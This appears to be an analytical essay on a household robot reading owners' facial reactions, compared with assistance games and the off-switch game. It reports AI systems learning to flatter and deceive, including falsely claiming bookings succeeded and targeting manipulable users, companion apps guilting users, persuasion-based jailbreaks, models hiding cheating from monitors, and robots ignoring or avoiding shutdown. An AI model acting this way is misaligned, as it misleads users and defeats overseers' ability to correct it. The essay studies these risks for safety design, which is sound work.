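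A designer may want more caution than that. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow a written specification, includes a specification under which the model should accept a worse expected outcome for less variance when consequences may be irreversible, on the grounds that people can usually return to missed opportunities but not undo catastrophic errors. For the stack with a 30% chance of harm, discarding after calm gains 0.39 on average but carries a 6% chance of losing 4. Under this specification, a robot might leave the stack even though the owner looks calm. This caution makes sense if the stack would be shredded, but much less if it would sit in a recycling bag in the kitchen until Thursday, where the owner could still retrieve it.

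### Looking more than once

A second look can make up for a weak signal, but not if it repeats the first look's error. Consider the robot that sees alarm in 50% of harmful cases and 30% of harmless ones. If the errors in two looks were independent, two calm reactions would lower the chance of harm to 18%, just below the 20% limit, and looking twice would be worth 0.04. But if the owner is calm both times because a flyer covers the contract, the second look adds nothing. The chance of harm is still 23%, and the robot discards the stack at an expected loss.

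Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One positive result puts the chance of disease at 6.5%, and two independent ones raise it to 83%. If the AI system only repeated the doctor's evidence, the chance would still be 6.5%.

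Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that several dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones. If n looks have normally distributed errors of the same size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.7, three looks are worth 1.25 independent ones, and no number of looks is worth more than about 1.43.

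People's judgments of faces suggest that correlations this high are plausible. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had 113 people decide three times whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. One person's answers in different rounds correlated at about 0.7, compared with 0.54 between different people. These correlations don't directly measure shared errors, because answers also agree when they are right. But averaging one person's answers also improved accuracy less than averaging different people's answers. People were right 82% of the time on their first try, which rose to 84% with one person's three answers averaged and 88.5% with answers from three people averaged. In a second experiment, leaving a week between rounds gave no clear extra benefit.

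Knowledgeable observers may gain even less from a second look. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within*, trained people to estimate how many asterisks they had seen. The trained people gave almost the same answer each time, so averaging their own answers no longer helped, but averaging answers from different people still did. This suggests that the home robot should ask a second person to look, or show the owner a different page, rather than hold up the same stack again.

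The robot also has to count every look. Suppose that, for the stack with a 30% chance of harm, it looks again whenever it sees alarm and discards the stack as soon as it sees a calm face. With up to three independent looks, each with 80% detection and 10% false alarms, it will discard about 49% of harmful stacks, compared with 20% for a single look. The expected payoff falls from 0.39 to 0.11. A real owner's face is also likely to relax after a while, whether or not the papers matter.

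### Reactions that arrive after the act

An alarm that comes after the robot has stopped watching has the same effect as a suppressed one. In the case with a 30% chance of harm, the robot therefore loses its whole gain if more than about 44% of alarms come too late. Many alarms could be that late. The arm that Stiber, Taylor and Huang built ignores reactions that begin more than three seconds after it last moved, and people took much longer than that, on average, to react to the coffee-making robot's errors.

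A late reaction is still useful if the robot can take the papers back out of the recycling bag. It would retrieve 31% of stacks, so discarding first and watching afterwards is worth 0.39 minus 0.31 times the loss from retrieving a stack. This is better than leaving the papers on the table if that loss is less than about 1.26, slightly more than the benefit of discarding junk. A stop-only rule would still forbid it, because the robot would be discarding papers it would otherwise leave alone, just to see how the owner reacts.

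If someone shows alarm only after a stack of paper has been shredded, their reaction can protect only the next stack. Software agents often create this problem for themselves. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task the agent should carry out and one it should hold back from. The best model got both right in only 59.5% of pairs. Some agents recognised that they should have held back only after taking an irreversible step. For example, an agent might cancel a flight and then discover that no suitable replacement was available.

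A user who gasps on learning that the agent has cancelled their flight has reacted correctly, but too late to save the booking. If the agent stops at that point, the user is left without a flight. The agent should check for a replacement and show the user the whole plan before it cancels anything, while the user's reaction can still change the outcome.

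## Manipulation of the person by the agent, and of the agent by people

Showing a user the whole plan helps only if the agent describes it fairly. An agent trained to get pleased reactions will tend to learn to describe plans in whatever way pleases people most.

Suppose training rewards the home robot whenever its owner looks calm while the robot holds up a stack of papers. Sometimes a pizza flyer happens to be on top. The owner looks calm more often when it is, so the robot learns to put a flyer on top every time. Nobody planned this, and the robot doesn't need to understand that it is deceiving anyone.

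In the earlier example with a 30% chance of harm, the robot saw a calm face for 90% of harmless stacks but only 20% of harmful ones. Suppose that with a flyer on top, it sees a calm face for 90% of both kinds. A calm face then leaves the chance of harm at 30%, so the robot can't use it to tell harmful stacks from harmless ones. The robot sees calm faces 90% of the time instead of 69%, which counts as an improvement in its training. But if it discards every stack that gets a calm face, its expected payoff falls from 0.39 to −0.45 per stack.

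### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

People were arguing about this problem long before any robot could read a face well. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, thought that laws such as Isaac Asimov's rules for robots would always be ambiguous, and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines as the source of their rewards, so that human happiness would reinforce their actions and unhappiness would discourage them.

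Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he suggested that the machine should care for each person as a mother cares for her children. He also thought that giving a machine any interests of its own would be very dangerous.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that a happiness drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces would satisfy this goal. He argued that the system would seem to work until it became powerful enough to replace people. In an email, Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness was linked to family, friends, freedom and meaningful work. He pointed out that babies first love their mothers for warmth, milk and smiles, and that these simple values grow into much richer ones. He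 wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that this had never made him want to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

Babies are a good example of how concern for a person can grow out of simple signals. But the same may not happen in every intelligent learner, because babies may have other drives that make it possible. Concern also doesn't always prevent manipulation, since adults who love each other still tell flattering lies.

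Hibbard also replied that Yudkowsky's objection would count against any value defined by something a machine can observe. That seems largely right, but it widens the problem. For example, a robot rewarded for rescuing contracts from the recycling could put contracts there itself in order to rescue them.

The two argued again in 2006, after Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied by email that any superintelligent system would recognise human expressions better than people do and wouldn't be fooled by a smiley face. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a face.

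Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the AI is its code, not something separate that checks whether the code does what the programmers meant. Early on, the AI can't make microscopic smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. By the time it can make them, it can make enough to outnumber any frowns from its programmers.

Yudkowsky agreed that the AI could tell a smiley face from a human one, but argued that noticing a difference doesn't determine which things count as good. His *Magical Categories* illustrates this with a story, possibly untrue, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to find camouflaged tanks. The network did perfectly on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on the Army's. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Sorting by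 tanks and sorting by weather both fitted every photograph it had learned from. In the same way, "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit every example in a training set that contains only people, cats and boats.

In his last reply in the exchange, Hibbard (2006) argued that people agree on most classifications, and that an intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if training rewarded agreement. This part of his argument has held up fairly well. The models that Hallmen and colleagues tested interpret faces much as human experts do, and are unlikely to mistake a smiley face for a person.

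But correct classification doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky argued that even if the AI's idea of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly, a powerful enough AI could fix people's faces in permanent smiles. The robot with the flyer does something similar on a small scale. The owner and the calm expression are both real, and the robot reads the expression correctly, but its mistake is in how it produced that expression.

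Hibbard had already changed his proposal by then, in the 2004 paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*. He no longer wanted engineers to set the machine's ability to recognise happiness in advance. Instead, one part of the machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, guided by whether people agreed with it. Another part would learn how to behave, with human happiness as its reward. The machine would give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that it wouldn't cause years of misery for a moment's pleasure. It would also count people who had died as maximally unhappy, so that it wouldn't be rewarded for killing unhappy people.

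Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem. If people's agreement decides what counts as happiness, the machine can produce agreement instead of smiles, perhaps by making large numbers of things that resemble programmers saying yes. A home robot might ask, "You're happy with how I tidied up, aren't you?", and the owner would probably say yes out of politeness.

Emphasizing long-term happiness is a better answer than Yudkowsky allows, at least for ordinary robots. An owner who discovers next month that a contract is missing will be upset, and a robot that expects this has a reason not to hide the contract under a flyer. But this deters the robot only if the owner would notice the loss and connect it with the robot. A robot that could make the owner blame the postal service would do just as well by its own measure.

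Hibbard came to accept that the original proposal was mistaken. His 2012 note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, describes the column as mainly about the politics of safe AI, with only an informal technical solution.

### Approval as a reward

Most people aren't ruthless manipulators, even though they care a great deal about each other's reactions. This is odd if rewarding a machine for people's reactions is so dangerous. To explain it, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical AI that learns the way the brain does, proposed in 2025 that the human brain has a built-in reward for approval. It feels good when someone we like or admire thinks well of us, and bad when they think badly of us.

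Byrnes argues that this reward also responds to imagined approval, perhaps thousands of times a day. Someone whose friends admire honesty can feel proud of telling the truth even when nobody will ever find out. Hiding a lie from those friends doesn't remove the discomfort of lying, because the reward responds to the person's own thoughts about the lie.

Rewards for machines usually depend only on what the machine visibly does. Byrnes imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects this to teach the robot to want people to notice it following the rules, rather than to take pride in following them. The same applies to the home robot if its reward depends on its owner's face. The owner can't frown at a contract hidden under a flyer, so the robot loses no reward by hiding it. Something like human pride would make the robot reluctant to hide the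 contract even if the owner smiled.

Byrnes doesn't conclude that engineers should simply copy this reward into machines. Even in people, he notes, the wish for approval leads to flattery, sugar-coating and blame-dodging as well as kindness. In a 2026 analysis, he worried that a machine would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, since seeming honest is what affects how people react. A machine that wanted people's approval now would flatter them, while one that wanted their approval eventually might take control and change their minds.

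Byrnes was also unsure whether human honesty depends on some small chance of getting caught, which a machine much more capable than the people around it might be able to eliminate. After arguing both sides, he concluded that a machine could keep good motives despite such a difference in power, but only if its designers set it up in a particular way. His favourite plan is to give a machine a strong dislike of being confused, in the hope that it will come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He expects even this plan to fail, but considers the alternatives worse.

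Byrnes's whole account is best treated as a hypothesis. He acknowledges that nobody has identified the groups of brain cells it relies on, and that engineers don't yet know how to build an equivalent. He also mostly sets aside language models. They learn by imitating people, so they pick up some of the behaviour that approval produces in people, but he takes no position on whether that behaviour will last as the models become more capable.

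A designer could still borrow from his account without building a new kind of reward. Before putting papers in the bag, the robot could estimate how its owner would react after seeing every page and everything the robot had done. This would discourage the robot from hiding the contract, because hiding it wouldn't change the estimate. But the robot would need to predict that reaction accurately, and it could learn to do so only from owners who had seen the whole stack.

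### What language models learn from pleased users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering. The model also reinforced people's doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

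OpenAI's usual tests had gone well, and the users who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Since OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Ratings are also deliberate, unlike most of an owner's facial expressions. An agent that learned from faces would receive many more reactions, and people would have less chance to think before giving them.

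A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that models can learn manipulation from user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The tasks included therapy-like conversations, advice about risky choices and help with bookings. In the booking task, models learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because the users gave their ratings before they could find out.

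The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users easy to manipulate. The models learned to recognise and manipulate these users while behaving well with almost everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. A home robot that did the same might be honest with most owners and cover contracts with flyers only for owners who never look underneath.

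Adding safety training sometimes reduced the manipulation, as did having another model filter out problematic conversations before training, but in other cases the models learned subtler forms of it. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how common it is in products.

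Users may not notice when an agent flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. An agent that took their satisfaction as a sign of good advice would have learned to flatter them.

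Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, can put pressure on people's feelings more directly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In 37% of them, the companion responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People mostly stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

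The study doesn't show why the apps behave this way. Their developers may have rewarded long conversations, or the models may be imitating clingy people in their training data. But the study does show that attention is a poor reward, because an angry user who writes three more messages looks more engaged than a contented one who says good night. A home robot that learned to keep its owner watching would have the same problem.

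### People who pretend

People can also mislead an agent on purpose, as Cui and colleagues warned, and faking alarm is easier to learn than faking calm. A child who gasps and sees the robot freeze learns immediately that gasping stops it, and will probably gasp again. Someone who fakes a smile to get the robot to discard a contract has to know that it is about to check a face, whose face it will check, and what it would do otherwise. But a fake smile can do much more damage if the robot treats calm as permission. A rule that lets reactions stop the robot but never authorize an action removes that danger, though a child could still stop the robot by gasping.

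In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) observed children in a Japanese shopping centre who kept blocking a robot's way, and some who kicked or punched it. The researchers programmed the robot to predict when this was likely and move away, often towards adults. The robot didn't read faces, and the children were exploiting the simpler rule that it stopped when someone stood in front of it. If it had also stopped for frightened faces, children could have stopped it from across the room by pretending to be afraid.

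False alarms also make real ones less useful. For the stacks with a 10% chance of harm, an honest reaction of alarm raises the robot's estimate of that chance to 47%, well above the 20% at which it should stop. Suppose someone fakes alarm in a share f of all cases, regardless of what the papers are. The robot then sees alarm in 0.8 + 0.2f of harmful cases and 0.1 + 0.9f of harmless ones. When f reaches about 32%, alarm raises the estimate to only 20%, and beyond that the robot would do better to ignore alarm. A bored child could therefore leave the household without this protection against real mistakes, even if the child never tried to get anything thrown away.

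The robot can limit this damage by tracking each person's reactions separately, so that it stops trusting the child without ignoring the parents. This is harder in a shopping centre, where most people are strangers. A robot that has stopped trusting the child might also ignore the child when the child sees a real danger. Pausing briefly for any alarm and then checking the papers would be safer than obeying or ignoring the child.

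Written appeals can also sway language models. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including appeals to emotion, to requests that models should refuse. Over ten attempts, these requests succeeded more than 92% of the time with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small version of Llama 2. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested classic persuasion techniques in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. The techniques raised the model's compliance with two objectionable requests from 33% to 72%.

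Both figures come from older models and cover emotional appeals together with other techniques, such as citing an authority, so they don't show how far distress alone would sway a current model. They still suggest that models can pick up people's responsiveness to social pressure along with their language.

A software agent can respond to distress without doing whatever the distressed person asks. Suppose a user writes in a panic that the agent must delete a shared folder immediately. The agent could treat the panic as a sign of urgency and a good reason to pay attention, ask what has happened and perhaps stop any running job. But the panic isn't evidence that the user owns the folder, so the agent could still check permission in the usual way.

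This doesn't protect people who are genuinely distressed and need the agent to act. If someone has a medical emergency and can't get into their records, a delay may harm them more than a mistaken disclosure would. An agent that becomes suspicious whenever people are upset would be particularly unhelpful to those who most need help. For such cases, designers need to provide a quick way to verify someone's identity or bring in a human, because the agent can't determine whether a story is true by being sympathetic or suspicious.

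### Keeping the reaction honest

The most direct defence against manipulation by the agent is to keep people's reactions out of its reward. A developer could reward the home robot based on whether the owner still has the papers they want a month later, and let it use faces only as evidence when it decides what to do with a stack of papers. The robot would then get no reward just for making the owner look calm.

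Manipulation could still arise in two ways. First, Everitt and Hutter found that even agents that treat a signal as evidence can have a motive to tamper with it. Second, developers can select for pleasing reactions by accident. If a company tests five versions of its robot and sells the one that makes owners look happiest, it has selected for happy faces even though it trained no version on them. OpenAI's trial users also liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. The rule would therefore have to cover how a company chooses between models as well as how it trains them, but few companies will want to ignore whether their customers are pleased.

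Another defence is to check the reaction against a second source. This works only if whoever influenced the first source couldn't also influence the second. Suppose a visitor has told the owner that the stack contains only flyers. The owner looks and sounds calm and says, "Yes, throw them out." The face, voice and words all agree because the owner believes the visitor. Reading the pages would help more than listening to the owner's voice, since the visitor's story doesn't change what is printed on them. But if the agent is unsure what the owner wants, it has to check with the owner at another time or without the visitor in the room.

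The robot should also record what it did before each reaction, including which page it showed and what it said, so that someone could check whether its way of presenting papers was producing the calm faces. For comparison, it would present some stacks, chosen at random, in a fixed and neutral way, such as fanning out the pages without comment. In the flyer example, owners would look calm at about 69% of the neutrally presented stacks and 90% of the others. A hundred stacks of each kind would be enough to make that gap obvious.

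However, an average can hide manipulation aimed at a few people. If the robot used the flyer trick only on the most trusting 2% of owners, the overall rate of calm would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. Investigators would have to look for owners whose reactions changed unusually with the presentation, which takes many more observations from each household. Keeping these records also conflicts with people's privacy. A log of the robot's actions, with "calm" or "alarmed" beside each, is less intrusive than video, but investigators can't use it to check whether the robot read the face correctly.

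Developers could instead penalise the agent for influencing its observer. They might compare how the owner reacts with how the owner would probably have reacted to a neutral presentation, and subtract points for the difference. This penalty would be hard to get right, because if the agent knows how developers detect influence, training may teach it to hide its influence rather than reduce it. Baker and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalised a model for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to hide the intention and often carried on cheating.

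Sometimes the owner needs the robot to influence their reaction. If the robot says, "There's a signed contract under these flyers," a calm owner may suddenly look horrified. A simple penalty on influence would teach the robot to keep quiet, because speaking up changes the owner's reaction far more than silence does. The penalty would have to exempt true and relevant information, but a robot can also mislead people with true statements, for example by reading out the nine flyers and leaving the contract until last. A fixed presentation that shows every page makes this harder, though it takes longer and the owner may stop looking before the end.

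## How consulting emotions compares with assistance games and the off-switch game

An owner who has seen every page can say whether to keep the stack, and the robot can follow that answer instead of interpreting a face. Researchers have studied such deference mainly through small mathematical games, which they use to work out when an agent gains by leaving a decision to a person. The same calculation applies when the agent relies on a person's facial expression.

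### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the model that researchers now call an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, who share one payoff:

1. Chance picks a starting situation and a value of θ, which stands for what the human cares about. The human learns θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is.
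2. The human and the robot each choose an action, and each sees what the other did.
3. Both get the same payoff, which depends on the situation, the two actions and θ.
4. The situation changes and they choose again, aiming for the highest total payoff.

The robot aims to help the human get what they want, without taking on the human's desires as its own. If it notices that someone craves coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person rather than learn to want coffee itself.

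Because the payoff is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, this person would make two paperclips. If they did the same here, the robot would conclude that paperclips are better and make 90 more, for a total value of 46.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, for a total of 51.

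An owner who knows that the robot is watching has a similar reason to exaggerate a frown. A facial expression can be one of the human's actions in an assistance game, so a robot can read faces and still be playing one. But a robot that expects people to be teaching will misread implicit feedback, because a person who smiles at a text message isn't trying to teach it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each value it might take. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Both players then get the same payoff:

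| Robot's move | If the human would allow the action | If the human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Waits | U | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to wait is:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The first term is the expected payoff from waiting. The second is the expected payoff from the better of the other two moves.

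For the home robot, switching off corresponds to leaving the stack on the table. With the payoffs from the earlier example (1 for discarding junk, −4 for discarding papers the owner needs) and a 30% chance of harm, the robot does best without the owner by leaving the stack, which is worth 0. An informed, rational owner allows the robot to discard all the junk and none of the needed papers, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and Δ is 0.7. With a 10% chance of harm, waiting is worth 0.9 and discarding at once is worth 0.5, so Δ is 0.4.

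With such an owner, Δ is never negative, because the owner picks the better of U and 0 for each stack, while a robot acting alone must make the same choice for every stack that looks the same to it. Δ is zero only when the robot is already sure which choice is better.

This depends on a link between the human's decision and the value of the action. Suppose a faulty switch allows half of all actions at random. For the stack with a 10% chance of harm, waiting would be worth only 0.25, compared with 0.5 for discarding at once, so the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

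Uncertainty gives the robot its reason to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew as it had more actions to choose from.

### A toddler in a self-driving car

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who usually chooses well but sometimes errs, especially when little is at stake:

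π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

If β is close to zero, the human is nearly always right. If β is very large, the human might as well toss a coin. With the home robot's payoffs, the formula gives these results:

| β | Owner allows discarding junk | Owner allows discarding needed papers | Δ at a 30% chance of harm | Δ at a 10% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
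| 2 | 62% | 12% | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 56% | 27% | 0.07 | −0.10 |

In the last row, the robot would do better to discard the safer stack without waiting, because this owner would stop it from throwing away a lot of junk.

If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot gains more from waiting when it is less certain and the human is more discerning. It gains less when its best guess is strong and the human might overrule it.

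An observer can provide useful evidence without being fit to make the decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car already has the right objective, which is to drive there safely, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But the car could still learn from the toddler's face. If the toddler starts screaming, the car could pull over and call a parent without letting the toddler decide where it goes.

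The error formula also assumes, optimistically, that people rarely make their worst mistakes. An owner who hasn't noticed a contract under a stack of flyers will let the robot discard that stack as readily as any other.

### A face in place of an answer

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and allow separate error rates for good and harmful actions. In words, the calculation in their proof is:

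Value of waiting = P(good) × P(allowed if good) × average gain − P(harmful) × P(allowed if harmful) × average loss

To apply this to emotions, let π(U) be the chance of a calm reaction, and suppose the robot discards the stack whenever its owner looks calm. With a 30% chance of harm and the reaction rates from the earlier example, the result is 0.39, the same as the value of looking.

An informed, explicit answer has an expected payoff of 0.7, which is 0.31 more than a glance. Asking is therefore better than glancing if its added burden is less than 0.31. For the stack with a 10% chance of harm, the expected payoff is 0.73 with a glance and 0.9 with an informed answer, so asking is better only if its added burden is less than 0.17.

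These figures assume that the owner knows what is in the stack. Suppose the owner always agrees to discard junk but sometimes agrees to discard needed papers too. At a 30% chance of harm, asking is worth no more than a glance once the owner wrongly agrees to discard about 26% of the harmful stacks, even with no extra penalty for asking. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, people failed to reject about 86% of the dangerous commands. If the owner made mistakes at that rate and the robot always obeyed, asking would have an expected payoff of −0.34, and the robot would do better to leave the stack alone.

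Wängberg and colleagues model a person who makes mistakes as someone who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for them. This model also covers sabotage, such as a visitor who arranges calm faces for contracts and alarmed ones for flyers.

### What a question can tell the person

A question can also give the person information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator can't see this from the floor. Taking the item is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so going ahead seems worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

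Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so a robot that expects the operator to say yes anyway will go ahead without asking, even with an action it knows to be dangerous. But if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the question works as a warning, and an operator who cares about the hazard will stop the robot. Tong's robot assigns a 50% chance to its operator caring, so asking about a hazard raises the expected payoff by 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320.

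The warning works only if the robot asks selectively, because the operator would learn nothing from its questions if it asked about every shelf. Tong's robot can't say what it has found, but a real one could say that the bracket is bent, which would be a useful warning however often it asked.

Glancing at the operator would have failed in the warehouse, because the operator would have looked calm. A home robot that has found a signature on page six should likewise mention it before asking the person anything or checking their reaction.

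### Who decides

A calm face and a spoken "yes" count the same in the formula, but they differ in who makes the decision. In the off-switch game, once the robot has chosen to wait, the human decides whether it goes ahead. A robot that reads a face still makes that decision itself, so reading faces gives the person no control.

If false alarms are common enough, a robot that is 90% sure a stack is junk does best to discard it even when its owner looks alarmed, overruling an objection it has noticed and weighed. A stop-only rule would give the owner some control, but only when the robot recognised the alarm, and the owner wouldn't know whether the robot had noticed a frown.

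*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between clarification and deferral. An agent that asks for clarification uses the answer to make its own decision, while one that defers hands the decision over. Consulting a person's facial expression is closer to clarification. Since a robot may ask a question for either purpose, its owner should know whether it has to follow the answer.

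Reading faces can also weaken an agent's reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, treats the absence of another source as a third condition for deference, alongside an agent with well-calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational human.

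A face is that kind of source. At a 30% chance of harm, an informed answer is worth 0.7 to a robot that hasn't glanced at its owner's face. After a glance, the answer is worth only 0.31 more on average (about 0.35 if the owner looked calm and 0.23 if the owner looked alarmed). If asking lowers the robot's payoff by 0.4, the robot will ask if it can't read faces and decide for itself if it can. Adding face reading to make a robot more responsive to its owner could therefore leave the owner making fewer of the decisions.

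### When the robot has the wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders and can choose whether to follow them. If its model is correct, a robot that infers the human's preferences from the orders does at least as well as one that always obeys. Always obeying is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations, such a robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features tended to obey, and still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers err on the side of obedience.

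They also suggest a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first several orders (ten in their experiment). For each order, it infers preferences from that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the same action. If its model is good, they nearly always should, because almost any sensible order is the best choice under some set of preferences. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying.

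Reading faces has the same weakness. If the robot's model doesn't include sentimental value, it can't understand why its owner winces at the loss of a child's drawing, and it may attribute the wince to a noise outside. But if the owner often reacts in ways the robot can't explain, the robot can infer that its model is probably missing something, and it should rely less on its own judgment.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an error in the robot's values can remove its reason to shut down. In his example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the robot calculate the risky action as worth 2 or 54.

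The faulty robot considers the risky action better in both possible cases, so learning from an order which one is true can't change its choice. It will cause the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected payoff is negative whatever the human does. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose to ignore it.

If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an expected payoff of 0.9. But the gain disappears if the robot finds a way to avoid the point where the command works. Carey also tries giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. This works if the robot would lose a little reward by avoiding the switch, but not if it would gain a little.

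Better face reading wouldn't fix such a robot. If the robot is convinced that an empty table is always best, it can recognise its owner's horror perfectly and still recycle the contract. Relying on faces also makes Carey's remedy harder to apply. He wants shutdown to depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified. A stop button can come close to meeting that standard, but a face reader is a large learned model that can fail in a dim kitchen.

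### Repeated rounds and costly answers

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines three more assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that getting an answer from the human carries no penalty.

In Freedman and Gleave's example of a longer game, the robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. An optimal robot stays on, because it can propose the other action in the next round. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human also reply "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If the human still chooses shutdown, the robot can conclude that nothing else is worth doing.

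A frown already works much like "wait". An owner who grimaces at one stack rarely wants the robot to shut down for the evening. The owner may want that after the third contract, but a frown doesn't express it clearly.

Human error is a bigger problem when the robot proposes a long plan, since long plans are hard to judge. Freedman and Gleave consider having the human approve one small action at a time, but that takes a lot of answers. They imagine a robot that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion, and conclude that it would be practically useless. When answering burdens the human, the optimal robot sometimes acts without asking, even when it isn't certain.

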